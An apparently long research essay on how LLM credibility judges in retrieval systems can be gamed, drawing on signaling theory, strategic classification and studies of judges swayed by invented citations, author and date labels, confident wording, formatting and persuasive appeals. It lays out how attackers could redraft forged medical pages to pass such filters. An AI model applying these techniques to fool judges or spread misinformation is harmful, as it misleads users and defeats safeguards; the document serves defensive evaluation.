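Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education adds nothing to productivity in this example.

If education costs both groups y, the second condition becomes y* < 1, which contradicts the first. No requirement can separate the groups, but one can still persist. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and the employer pays 1.5, the average value, to anyone who meets a requirement of 0.4 and pays 1 to the rest. Everyone meets the requirement because doing so costs 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. The employer learns nothing from the requirement and never sees evidence against it. Spence described such requirements as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information."

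A reference list could become a requirement like this for web pages, and honest writers may even find it harder to meet than attackers do. An honest medical writer has to find studies, read them and make sure they support the text, while an attacker can have a language model produce a list of plausible titles in seconds. An honest writer also has to know where the evidence is weak to hedge properly, while an attacker only needs a sentence that sounds cautious.

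Employers in Spence's model also see how productive the people they hire are, and revise their beliefs about education before the next round. A health assistant rarely gets feedback that a page it used was forged, so its judge may keep relying on a cue long after attackers have copied it.

Online hiring provides some evidence of what happens when a written signal becomes easier to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and tailored proposals predicted that a worker would complete the job. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer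 predicted whether the workers they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

The researchers then used data from before language models to simulate a market with no written signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool in April 2023. Applicants used it for only 16.8% of cover letters, yet the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores on the platform, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Some applicants were probably also using GPT-4, which came out a month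 earlier, so the 16.8% figure understates how much AI-written text employers saw.

These applicants weren't attacking anyone, but the same mechanism applies to forged pages, and it hurts honest writers when others copy their signal. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a more general model to show that as the stakes rise or a signal gets easier to manipulate, the signal reveals more about people's skill at gaming it and less about how they would otherwise behave. Showing the signal to more observers can also make it less informative for those who already use it. A cue that works for one company's filter might therefore become less useful when other companies adopt it.

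### Statements that a reader can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers whose claims buyers can verify after the sale. A jeweler can guarantee a diamond's weight in writing and take the stone back if it weighs less. A doctor can't offer a similar guarantee of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, because that claim is too vague to verify.

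When false statements are impossible, even silence is informative. In one of the article's examples, a seller has a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six," buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven." Without a label, they conclude the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best by stating the true number. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide data but can't misreport it, provided the buyer can tell when something is missing.

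A citation's value as evidence depends on whether the reader checks it. An invented reference fails if the judge opens the cited study to confirm that it supports the claim, but it works as well as a real one if the judge only notices that the page has references. By Grossman's reasoning, buyers would treat a claim that a seller could guarantee but doesn't as if the seller had said nothing. A judge following the same rule would give no credit for a reference it hadn't opened.

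This rule would penalize honest pages, many of which make true statements without sources because their authors weren't writing for a system that would check them. Checking can also take more effort than it is worth. Grossman points out that explaining a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers to a patient might take four years of medical training. Similarly, a system might be able to confirm that a study exists but not judge whether its methods support the conclusion.

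*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) combines cheap talk and verifiable disclosure in a single model. The sender's cost of lying grows with the size of the lie and is scaled by a number k. When k is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk. As k grows very large, senders come close to telling the truth. In between, almost all senders exaggerate, receivers discount what they read, and the senders making the highest claims become impossible to tell apart. A sender who reported the truth would seem worse than they were, because receivers expect exaggeration. An honest page written in modest prose could be underrated for the same reason.

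In these models, when honest and dishonest senders want the same response from the reader, a signal distinguishes them only if the dishonest ones would lose more by faking it than they would gain, or if the reader can check it. Kartik lists several deterrents to lying: the liar may face a penalty if caught, falsifying a report takes work, and many people dislike lying. These deterrents are weak for an attacker who publishes anonymously and has a language model write the text.

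### Classifiers and the people who try to pass them

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students from homes with more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose students, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

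They modeled the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, which is a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change those features, but loses points for doing so. Acceptance is worth +1 point to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will give up as many as 2 points to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Jury tries to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features.

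If changing a feature takes effort or money, Jury can respond by raising the acceptance threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people who score 50 or more deserve acceptance. Jury sets the threshold at 52 to keep out people below 50 who could raise their scores. Deserving people who score 50 or 51 then have to spend effort or money to reach 52.

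If a feature takes no effort to change, raising the threshold on it doesn't help, because everyone can meet any threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that when the total effort is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, whoever sets the classification rule can do just as well by ignoring the features that take no effort to change. Credibility cues that an attacker can add without effort are therefore useless against an attacker who responds to the rule, however well those cues separate documents in a fixed test.

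The researchers tested their approach on 7,076 user comments from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Half of the comments were spam. They scored each feature by how much a spammer would lose by changing it. Lengthening a message or adding capital letters scored low. Removing a web link or phone number scored higher, since the spam might exist only to spread it. In simulations, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the scores were partly wrong. The researchers calculated the spammers' responses rather than observing them, so the experiment tests the method but not how real spammers behave.

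Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer its rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a Contestant who must estimate an unpublished rule from data. Credibility checks are especially easy to imitate because researchers have published their scoring prompts, and an attacker can give a similar prompt to any capable model.

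A defender also cannot always calculate the best rule in advance. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for some cost functions, getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the defender knows the right answer for every person in the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the global optimum as computationally intractable, and considers a weaker, local kind of optimum instead.

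### Testing against an adaptive attacker

In the game between Jury and Contestant, the defender moves first. A test with a fixed set of forgeries reverses the order, because the researchers choose a prompt and a threshold that work well against forgeries that already exist. Such a test measures how often attackers use a cue when they have no reason to, which is the 20% in the first row of the table, but it can't estimate the 95% in the last row.

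For this reason, researchers in adversarial machine learning have recently called for adaptive evaluation, in which testers know how a defense works and redesign any attack that fails. To test a credibility check this way, researchers would first choose a judge, a prompt and a threshold. They would then rewrite each forged page to raise its score while keeping the false claim, and check whether the answering model accepts it. A page that passes only because it no longer contains anything false doesn't count as a successful attack.

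The results need to include the number of attempts, because an attacker who gets past a filter 9% of the time with one draft can get past it 85% of the time with twenty. They also need to include the share of honest documents that the filter rejects. Even then, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that particular attackers failed with a particular budget. Others may find a better method.

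### When the argument is weaker

Many attackers don't adapt, and a filter can be worthwhile because of them. Return to the 2,000 documents, and suppose that a fraction a of the malicious ones come from attackers who use the cue 95% of the time, while the rest still use it 20% of the time. The share of malicious documents with the cue is then:

0.20 + 0.75a

The filter stops helping only when adaptive attackers write 80% of the malicious documents (a = 0.8), because it then accepts malicious and honest documents at the same rate, 80%. If adaptive attackers write a quarter of the malicious documents, 2.5% of the accepted documents are malicious, half the starting rate. The filter is still useful against careless misinformation, though it also rejects a fifth of the honest documents.

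The average does not show which attackers get through. In that case, adaptive attackers write 25% of the malicious documents but 61% of the malicious ones the filter accepts. The attackers with the most to gain have the most reason to adapt, so a filter could reduce the total number of malicious documents accepted and still stop few of the forgeries that matter most.

The argument is also weaker when the judge knows that the attacker's claim is false. An attacker can freely change the burn page's tone, format and references, but can't remove the claim that ice speeds healing without giving up the attack. If the judge knows that people shouldn't put ice on burns and rates the page on that basis, better prose may not help the attacker.

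Redrafting a false claim helps an attacker less when the judge can recognize the claim as false however it is worded, because the drafts no longer pass or fail independently. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of false claims in any wording and passes 90% of drafts of the rest. A random draft then has a 9% chance of passing. An attacker who tries 20 drafts of each claim succeeds on only about 10% of claims, compared with 85% if the drafts were independent. Both cases have the same pass rate for single drafts, so a test should include several drafts of each claim.

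An attacker can respond by weakening the claim. "Ice may ease some minor burns" is harder to reject than "ice heals burns," but less useful to the attacker, so the defense helps even if the page passes. The attacker can also choose topics the judge knows little about, such as a new drug or an obscure product.

Researchers can separate a judge's response to a text's claims from its response to the style by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If adding references and careful hedges to a false claim raises its score, the judge is rewarding something an attacker can add with little effort. If the score drops when a true claim is replaced with a false one in otherwise identical prose, the judge is using at least some knowledge of the subject.

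## How citations, tone, hedging and argument change a model's verdict

Several teams have tested whether a model judge changes its verdict when a text's references, tone or stated author change but its substance stays the same. Most of these judges were instructed to grade the quality of answers, math solutions or research papers rather than their credibility, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a real credibility check. But builders use the same kind of general-purpose model for both jobs, and an attacker can change the same features.

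Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions and looked at which pages the answers followed. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This didn't help defenders much, because the writer of a page controls its relevance too. Later experiments have found that references, labels and hedges do change verdicts, though not always in the direction an attacker would want.

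### References, real and invented

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested model judges for 12 kinds of bias with a framework called CALM. To test the effect of authority, they had a judge choose the better of two answers, then choose again after a language model had added an invented but plausible source to one answer, such as a book with an author, year and page number. They also had each judge repeat comparisons with nothing changed, since a judge's verdict may change by chance.

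| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a plain repeat | Verdicts that changed after an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 22.1% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% |

The citation had a large effect on ChatGPT and a moderate one on GPT-4o and Qwen2. The test used only 150 comparisons, so the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could be due to chance.

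These rates count changes in either direction, so they alone don't show that the citations helped. But in the case studies, the judges' explanations favored answers with citations, even though the sources didn't exist. Invented web addresses affected every judge less than invented quotations or book references did, and they are also the easiest of the three for a system to check.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, got the opposite result when they tried to raise a chatbot's score by adding references. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a chatbot's replies with a baseline model's. In one version, they sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects and added genuine references on the relevant subject to the end of every reply. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them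 through the reply in a formal citation style.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the first version lowered the chatbot's score by 49% and the second by 48%. The judge often called the citations unnecessary and gave them as a reason for marking the reply down.

Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Ye and colleagues added one source written to match the answer, while Feuer and colleagues added several, which in the first version matched only the general subject. Many of the benchmark's questions concern programming and other technical work, where a formal bibliography looks odd in a reply. The benchmark's standard instructions to the judge also favor concise answers. Feuer and colleagues conclude that an attacker may still be able to exploit references but would have to do so precisely. Their result is weak evidence about the forged page on burns, because a reference list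 is normal on a medical page.

### Labels for the author and the date

A label can change a model's verdict on a text even when the text stays the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt labeled each text with who had written it or when. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often each model chose the first text when it had the more favorable label.

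GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 62% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a human expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini's figures for the same date labels were 58% and 42%.

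Labels attributing the explanations to a human, a language model or an unknown source moved the verdicts by only 3 to 7 percentage points, which could be noise with 100 pairs. Some effects on the stories were larger. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the other to a language model, but 61% when the labels were swapped.

None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label; they attributed the verdicts to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. A developer who read a judge's explanations to learn which cues it relied on might therefore notice the invented citations in CALM but would miss these labels. But the prompt asked for only a brief reason and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so it did little to elicit mention of anything else.

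The researchers put the labels in the prompt, outside the texts being judged, where an attacker usually can't write. But if a system copies a page's byline and date into the judge's prompt, an attacker who wrote the page also supplies the label.

Labels can affect people more than models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization. Each participant saw all the comments either with no label or with the same label, which said the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same conditions.

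People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average. The average was 2.53 when the label named an AI, but 3.35 when it named a human and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance. Ratings of the sound comments hardly changed, so the label mattered only when the reasoning was bad. The models' ratings were nearly the same under every label, with no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons.

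This is good evidence that current models can ignore a label when they judge an argument's structure. It doesn't cover claims of expertise, because the comments were labeled only as written by a human or an AI. In the earlier study, GPT-4o responded more than twice as strongly to "expert" as to "human".

### Hedged and confident wording

Model judges tend to penalize hedging. A careful reader might instead take it as a sign of reliability, because an honest medical writer hedges where the evidence is weak. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added hedges or confident phrases to answers without changing the facts. The judges' task was easy, since they saw the question and a reference answer and only had to decide whether the answer being graded was correct.

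GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers in one set when the wording was plain, 91.2% when it was confident, and 73.7% when it was hedged. The much smaller Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% with plain wording and 47.8% with hedged wording. Hedging lowered Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate by 3 points, while GPT-4-Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than the plain ones.

Hedging made most of the judges reject more answers, both right and wrong, and didn't help them tell the two apart. Some of the hedges were strong. One answer began by saying that the writer could not give a definitive answer, which a strict grader might treat as a refusal. But human graders were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain and confident ones (87.3%).

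The same penalty appears with much newer models and much longer texts. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, half of which had been accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once confidently and once with hedging, with instructions to leave the claims, evidence and structure unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance.

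| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only the confident version accepted | Only the hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

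Every reviewer scored the confident versions higher, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap was only 0.1 to 0.8 points, but it changed many decisions when a reviewer's scores were near the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the two versions average scores of 4.6 and 4.2, on either side of the 4.5 threshold. For about one paper in five, it accepted the confident version and rejected the other. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL also scored the confident versions clearly higher, but they rated nearly everything far above the threshold. Similarly, in a credibility filter, a small change in wording matters most for documents that score close to the cutoff.

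The effect comes mainly from a penalty on hedges. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, much closer to the 0.8 in the confident versions than to the 13.6 in the hedged ones. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores all three gave. Removing confident phrases had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude.

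Hedging a claim can also weaken it, and a reviewer may reasonably score a weaker claim lower. The researchers checked for this by measuring each version's factual consistency with the original, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The hedged versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. When the researchers removed the hedging and boosting phrases, the hedged versions' score rose to 0.935. The content therefore changed a little, but probably not enough to justify rejecting a fifth of the papers.

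The reviewers again gave reasons other than the confident tone for their verdicts. Their reviews of the confident versions were more positive about the presentation, which had changed, but also about the methods, theory and contribution, which were meant to stay the same.

Some changes in style had no significant effect. The researchers also produced versions with features that linguists associate with either native or non-native English writing, such as a wider or narrower vocabulary, all in correct academic English. None of the six reviewers significantly preferred either version.

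These results suggest that many judges would rate the forged burn page lower because of its careful sentence about the limits of the evidence. The attacker can delete that sentence. An honest writer who deleted a similar one would misstate the evidence, so a filter that penalizes hedging puts honest pages at a disadvantage. A judge asked about credibility rather than quality might reward hedges instead, and an attacker could then put the sentence back.

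### Emotion, formatting and clinical style

Judges also respond to tone. When Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to math and science questions in an emotional tone, the judges changed 20% to 35% of their verdicts, compared with at most 3% when they judged the same text twice. They generally preferred unemotional text. Fearful wording had the largest effect and cheerful wording the smallest. This preference may help against alarmist health posts, but a forger can avoid the penalty by writing calmly.

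Tone can affect a model's verdict more than accuracy does. Feuer and colleagues altered one chatbot's replies in several ways, one at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version. Rewriting the replies sarcastically cut the chatbot's score by 96%, and making them as short as possible cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each reply cut it by only 13%.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The judge's instructions called for a friendly tone, so penalizing sarcasm was reasonable. One wrong fact in a long reply also leaves most of the reply correct, but a forged page may need only one false fact to mislead. The 63% drop is harder to explain, because the instructions listed conciseness as a virtue.

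Headings and bullet points can also change a model's verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, so they mostly did not share the models' preference.

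The type of a medical document may give it more authority than its layout does. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the study included general-purpose and medical models, and the false information appeared in hospital discharge notes, simulated clinical cases and social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than social media conversations did.

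HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, as saying that a claim's wording matters more to these models than its correctness. The comparison between discharge notes and social media can't establish this by itself, because the two contained different errors. A made-up recommendation in a discharge note may be harder to recognize as false than a health myth that has circulated online for years. A cleaner test would use the same false claim in both formats.

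*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also compared false claims presented neutrally with false claims supported by a fallacious argument. Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim. The exceptions were slippery-slope arguments and appeals to authority, which raised acceptance in the combined results. Appeals to authority also raised it in the simulated clinical cases. Larger models tended to be less susceptible.

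### Persuasion

An attacker can also argue with the model. *The Earth is Flat because...* (Xu et al., 2023) tested this on the models of the time by asking factual questions and then arguing for wrong answers over several turns. The models often abandoned their initially correct answers. A web page can't respond to a model's objections, but it can include wording meant to influence whoever grades it.

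Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested such wording on 14 model judges. They collected problems from six sets of math questions and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. They then added a short appeal to each solution and compared the scores, from 0 to 5, with and without it. The appeals fell into seven categories:

- consistency with the judge's earlier decisions
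- agreement by a majority of people
- approval by an expert
- flattery of the judge
- the effort the writer had put in, which they called reciprocity
- pity for the writer's difficult circumstances
- the judge's identity as a logical and accurate model

None of these appeals affects whether a solution is right. Hwang and colleagues report detailed results for four judges on all six question sets, or 24 tests of each appeal. Appeals to effort raised the score in 23 tests, consistency in 22, identity in 20, expert approval in 18, a majority in 11 and pity in 7.

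The increases were modest. A successful appeal to consistency raised the score by 3.55% on average, and the largest increase in these tests was 8.0%, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The averages leave out the tests in which an appeal failed or backfired, so they overstate what an attacker could expect from a single attempt. Combining two appeals had a larger effect: with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, appealing to both consistency and identity raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the question set.

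These appeals lowered the score GPT-4o gave in 28 of its 42 tests. Claims that a majority agreed lowered it on all six question sets, by as much as 6.5%, and expert approval, flattery and pity each lowered it on five. Appeals to effort still raised it on five of the six. Hwang and colleagues describe every judge they tested as vulnerable, and at least one appeal did work on each. But an attacker who chose an appeal at random would have lost points with GPT-4o more often than gained them. Testing the appeals on a similar model first could help the attacker avoid those losses.

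### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the task. A slight nudge can change a judge's choice between two similar texts but may not change its rating on a five-point scale. This may partly explain why labels affected GPT-4o's choices between explanations but not the ratings of fallacious comments. The two experiments also used mostly different models, so comparing them can't settle whether the task caused the difference.

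Ye and colleagues found that biases affected judges more on user-preference data than on math and science questions. They suggest that when one answer is clearly better, a cue can't outweigh the difference. However, they mostly tested different biases on the two kinds of data, and the judges' strong reaction to emotional tone came from the math and science questions. Knowing the right answer doesn't always protect a judge either, since the judges that rejected hedged answers had a reference answer.

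Results also differ between models. GPT-4-Turbo hardly reacted to invented citations or hedges, while the later GPT-4o reacted to both. Markdown barely affected GPT-4o but strongly influenced four other judges. Larger models were less sensitive to hedges in tests by Lee and colleagues, but Hwang and colleagues found that persuasion succeeded more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 8B version. Builders therefore can't assume that a newer or larger judge will resist a particular cue, and need to test each judge they use, including any replacement.

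The third factor is how well a cue suits the text. GPT-4o usually penalized an expert's approval in a math solution, and GPT-4o-mini usually penalized a formal bibliography in a chatbot's reply about code. Both cues are strange in those texts. An invented book reference in an answer, or a false recommendation in a discharge note, is less conspicuous. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly by placing the same cue in texts where it does and doesn't belong.

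If it is right, the negative results offer limited reassurance. They show that crude versions of a cue can fail, but an adaptive attacker would look for one that works. A judge that penalizes most cues is still weak if a plain, calm, confident page can fool it.

### Whether better prompts help

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the cue. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B to disregard attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution on one set of math problems. The instruction reduced the effect of some appeals, including those to consistency and pity, but did little against appeals to identity and effort. Lee and colleagues found that changes to the prompt made judges less sensitive to hedges and confident phrases but did not solve the problem.

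Another common remedy is to have the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. In Hwang and colleagues' test, this tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often worked the persuasive language into its own justification. Soumik got better results against formatting, with step-by-step reasoning lowering the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The results may differ because persuasive sentences, unlike bullet points, give the judge something to repeat in its reasoning.

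Soumik compared nine strategies. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions with human verdicts, the best general strategy combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring guide and ran each comparison twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order. If the two runs disagreed, it recorded a tie. This strategy raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

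Judges that agreed more with people weren't always less biased. The same combined strategy slightly increased Claude's preference for Markdown, to 0.73. A builder who checked only the agreement rate would wrongly think the judge had become more resistant to formatting.

LLMBar more closely resembles a credibility check, because one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial features that make it attractive. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B gained 3 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 83.5%. Running each comparison in both orders and recording disagreements as ties lowered accuracy for several judges. GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because the rule discarded correct verdicts.

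Soumik didn't test citations, claimed expertise, hedges or emotional tone. The attractive answers also came from a fixed benchmark, so an adaptive attacker would probably lower Claude's 87.0% score.

A judge can also look for these cues. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to identify which bias a judging prompt might trigger, and each recognized the authority cases 84% of the time. A system could use this to flag many suspicious citations, but legitimate pages have citations too, and the check doesn't establish whether the cited source exists.

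Removing a cue before the judge sees it may work better than asking the judge to ignore it. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same formatting before judging them. A credibility check could also strip bylines and unverified references and rewrite every page in the same neutral style, although none of these experiments tested such a system. The rewriting would have to keep hedges that honestly describe the evidence. It would also leave false claims in place, so the judge would still need to know that ice is bad for burns to reject a page that recommends it.

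## What misinformation research found about judging by appearance

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested how the named source of a text affects its readers. Students in a Yale history course received booklets of four short articles, on antihistamine sales, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the same text came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier survey, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

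The researchers asked for the students' opinions before the reading, immediately afterward and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Right after reading, the share of students who had moved toward an article's position exceeded the share who had moved away from it by 23.0 percentage points under a trusted name and 6.6 points under a distrusted one. For the submarine article, the gap was 36.0 points with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s. For the movie theater article, it was slightly larger under the distrusted name. The name had little effect on what students learned, since they did about equally well on a quiz about the articles' facts whichever name they saw.

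Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. The net change had fallen to about 12% for trusted names and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the distrusted source. The experiment had no articles with a neutral name, so it can't show whether the trusted names made the articles more persuasive or the distrusted ones made them less so.

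### What web readers notice

On the web, readers also judge a source by how its pages look. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) asked 2,684 people each to compare the credibility of two live websites on a similar topic, drawn from a set of 100, and to explain their ratings. Of the comments, 46.1% mentioned the look of the site, 14.3% the accuracy of its information, and 8.8% the identity of its operator. For health sites, 41.8% of comments mentioned looks.

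In a poll of 1,500 American internet users earlier that year, respondents said features such as a privacy policy were vital to a site's credibility, but fewer than 1% of the comments in the new study mentioned a privacy policy. The comments show what people noticed and wrote down, which may differ from what changed their ratings. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts paid much less attention to a site's looks and more to the quality of its information.

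In *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, Metzger and Flanagin (2015) explain that whether readers use shortcuts to judge credibility depends on their ability and motivation. Readers who know the subject, have time and face a serious decision tend to examine more of the evidence. Others go by a few surface features or a gut feeling. This can be a sensible way to save effort, and Metzger and Flanagin cite growing evidence that simple rules can work as well as more demanding methods.

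Metzger and Flanagin cite an argument from 2000 that trusting a source's credentials works only when there are few sources and publishing is difficult. This is close to Spence's condition for a useful signal. When publishing a medical text required a press and an editor, its appearance was evidence about the organization behind it, but now anyone can produce a page that looks the same.

### Fact-checkers who left the page

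Even expert readers judge a website poorly when they don't look beyond it. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants evaluated live websites while thinking aloud, and could leave a site to search for anything. The researchers recorded their screens.

In the first task, participants read articles about bullying from two groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organization of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's page had an official-looking logo, an abstract, a doctor's byline and ten references.

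The second task used minimumwage.com, a site arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organization. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. The third task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure.

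| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Conclusion about the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Conclusion about minimumwage.com, before a hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the public relations firm, with or without a hint | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Answer about the lawsuit and its sourcing (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

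Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable than the College's. Half of the historians didn't clearly choose either one, and 60% of the students chose the College's. Seven historians mentioned the College's references, often as a reason to trust the page. Those references included articles from refereed journals, but also two Yahoo News blogs and an entry from the Free Dictionary.

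The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and opened new browser tabs to see what others had written about the group. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*, as opposed to vertical reading, in which people scroll up and down a single site. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the page and then read the College's Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper reporting. The evaluation took less than two minutes.

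Careful reading of minimumwage.com could not have revealed the public relations firm, because neither that site nor the institute's own site mentioned it. One fact-checker found the firm through a reference site that quoted a *New York Times* reporter. The reporter had visited the institute's address and seen no sign that the institute had an office there, which no wording on its website could have changed. The fact-checker then opened a radio story to confirm the quotation.

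Searching didn't always work. One historian typed the name of the minimum wage site into Google without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organization behind it. The fact-checkers knew that companies try to raise their pages in search rankings, so they read the addresses and snippets before opening any result. This made them the slowest group in the lawsuit task, at 2 minutes 8 seconds compared with the students' 1 minute 42 seconds, but their answers had better sources.

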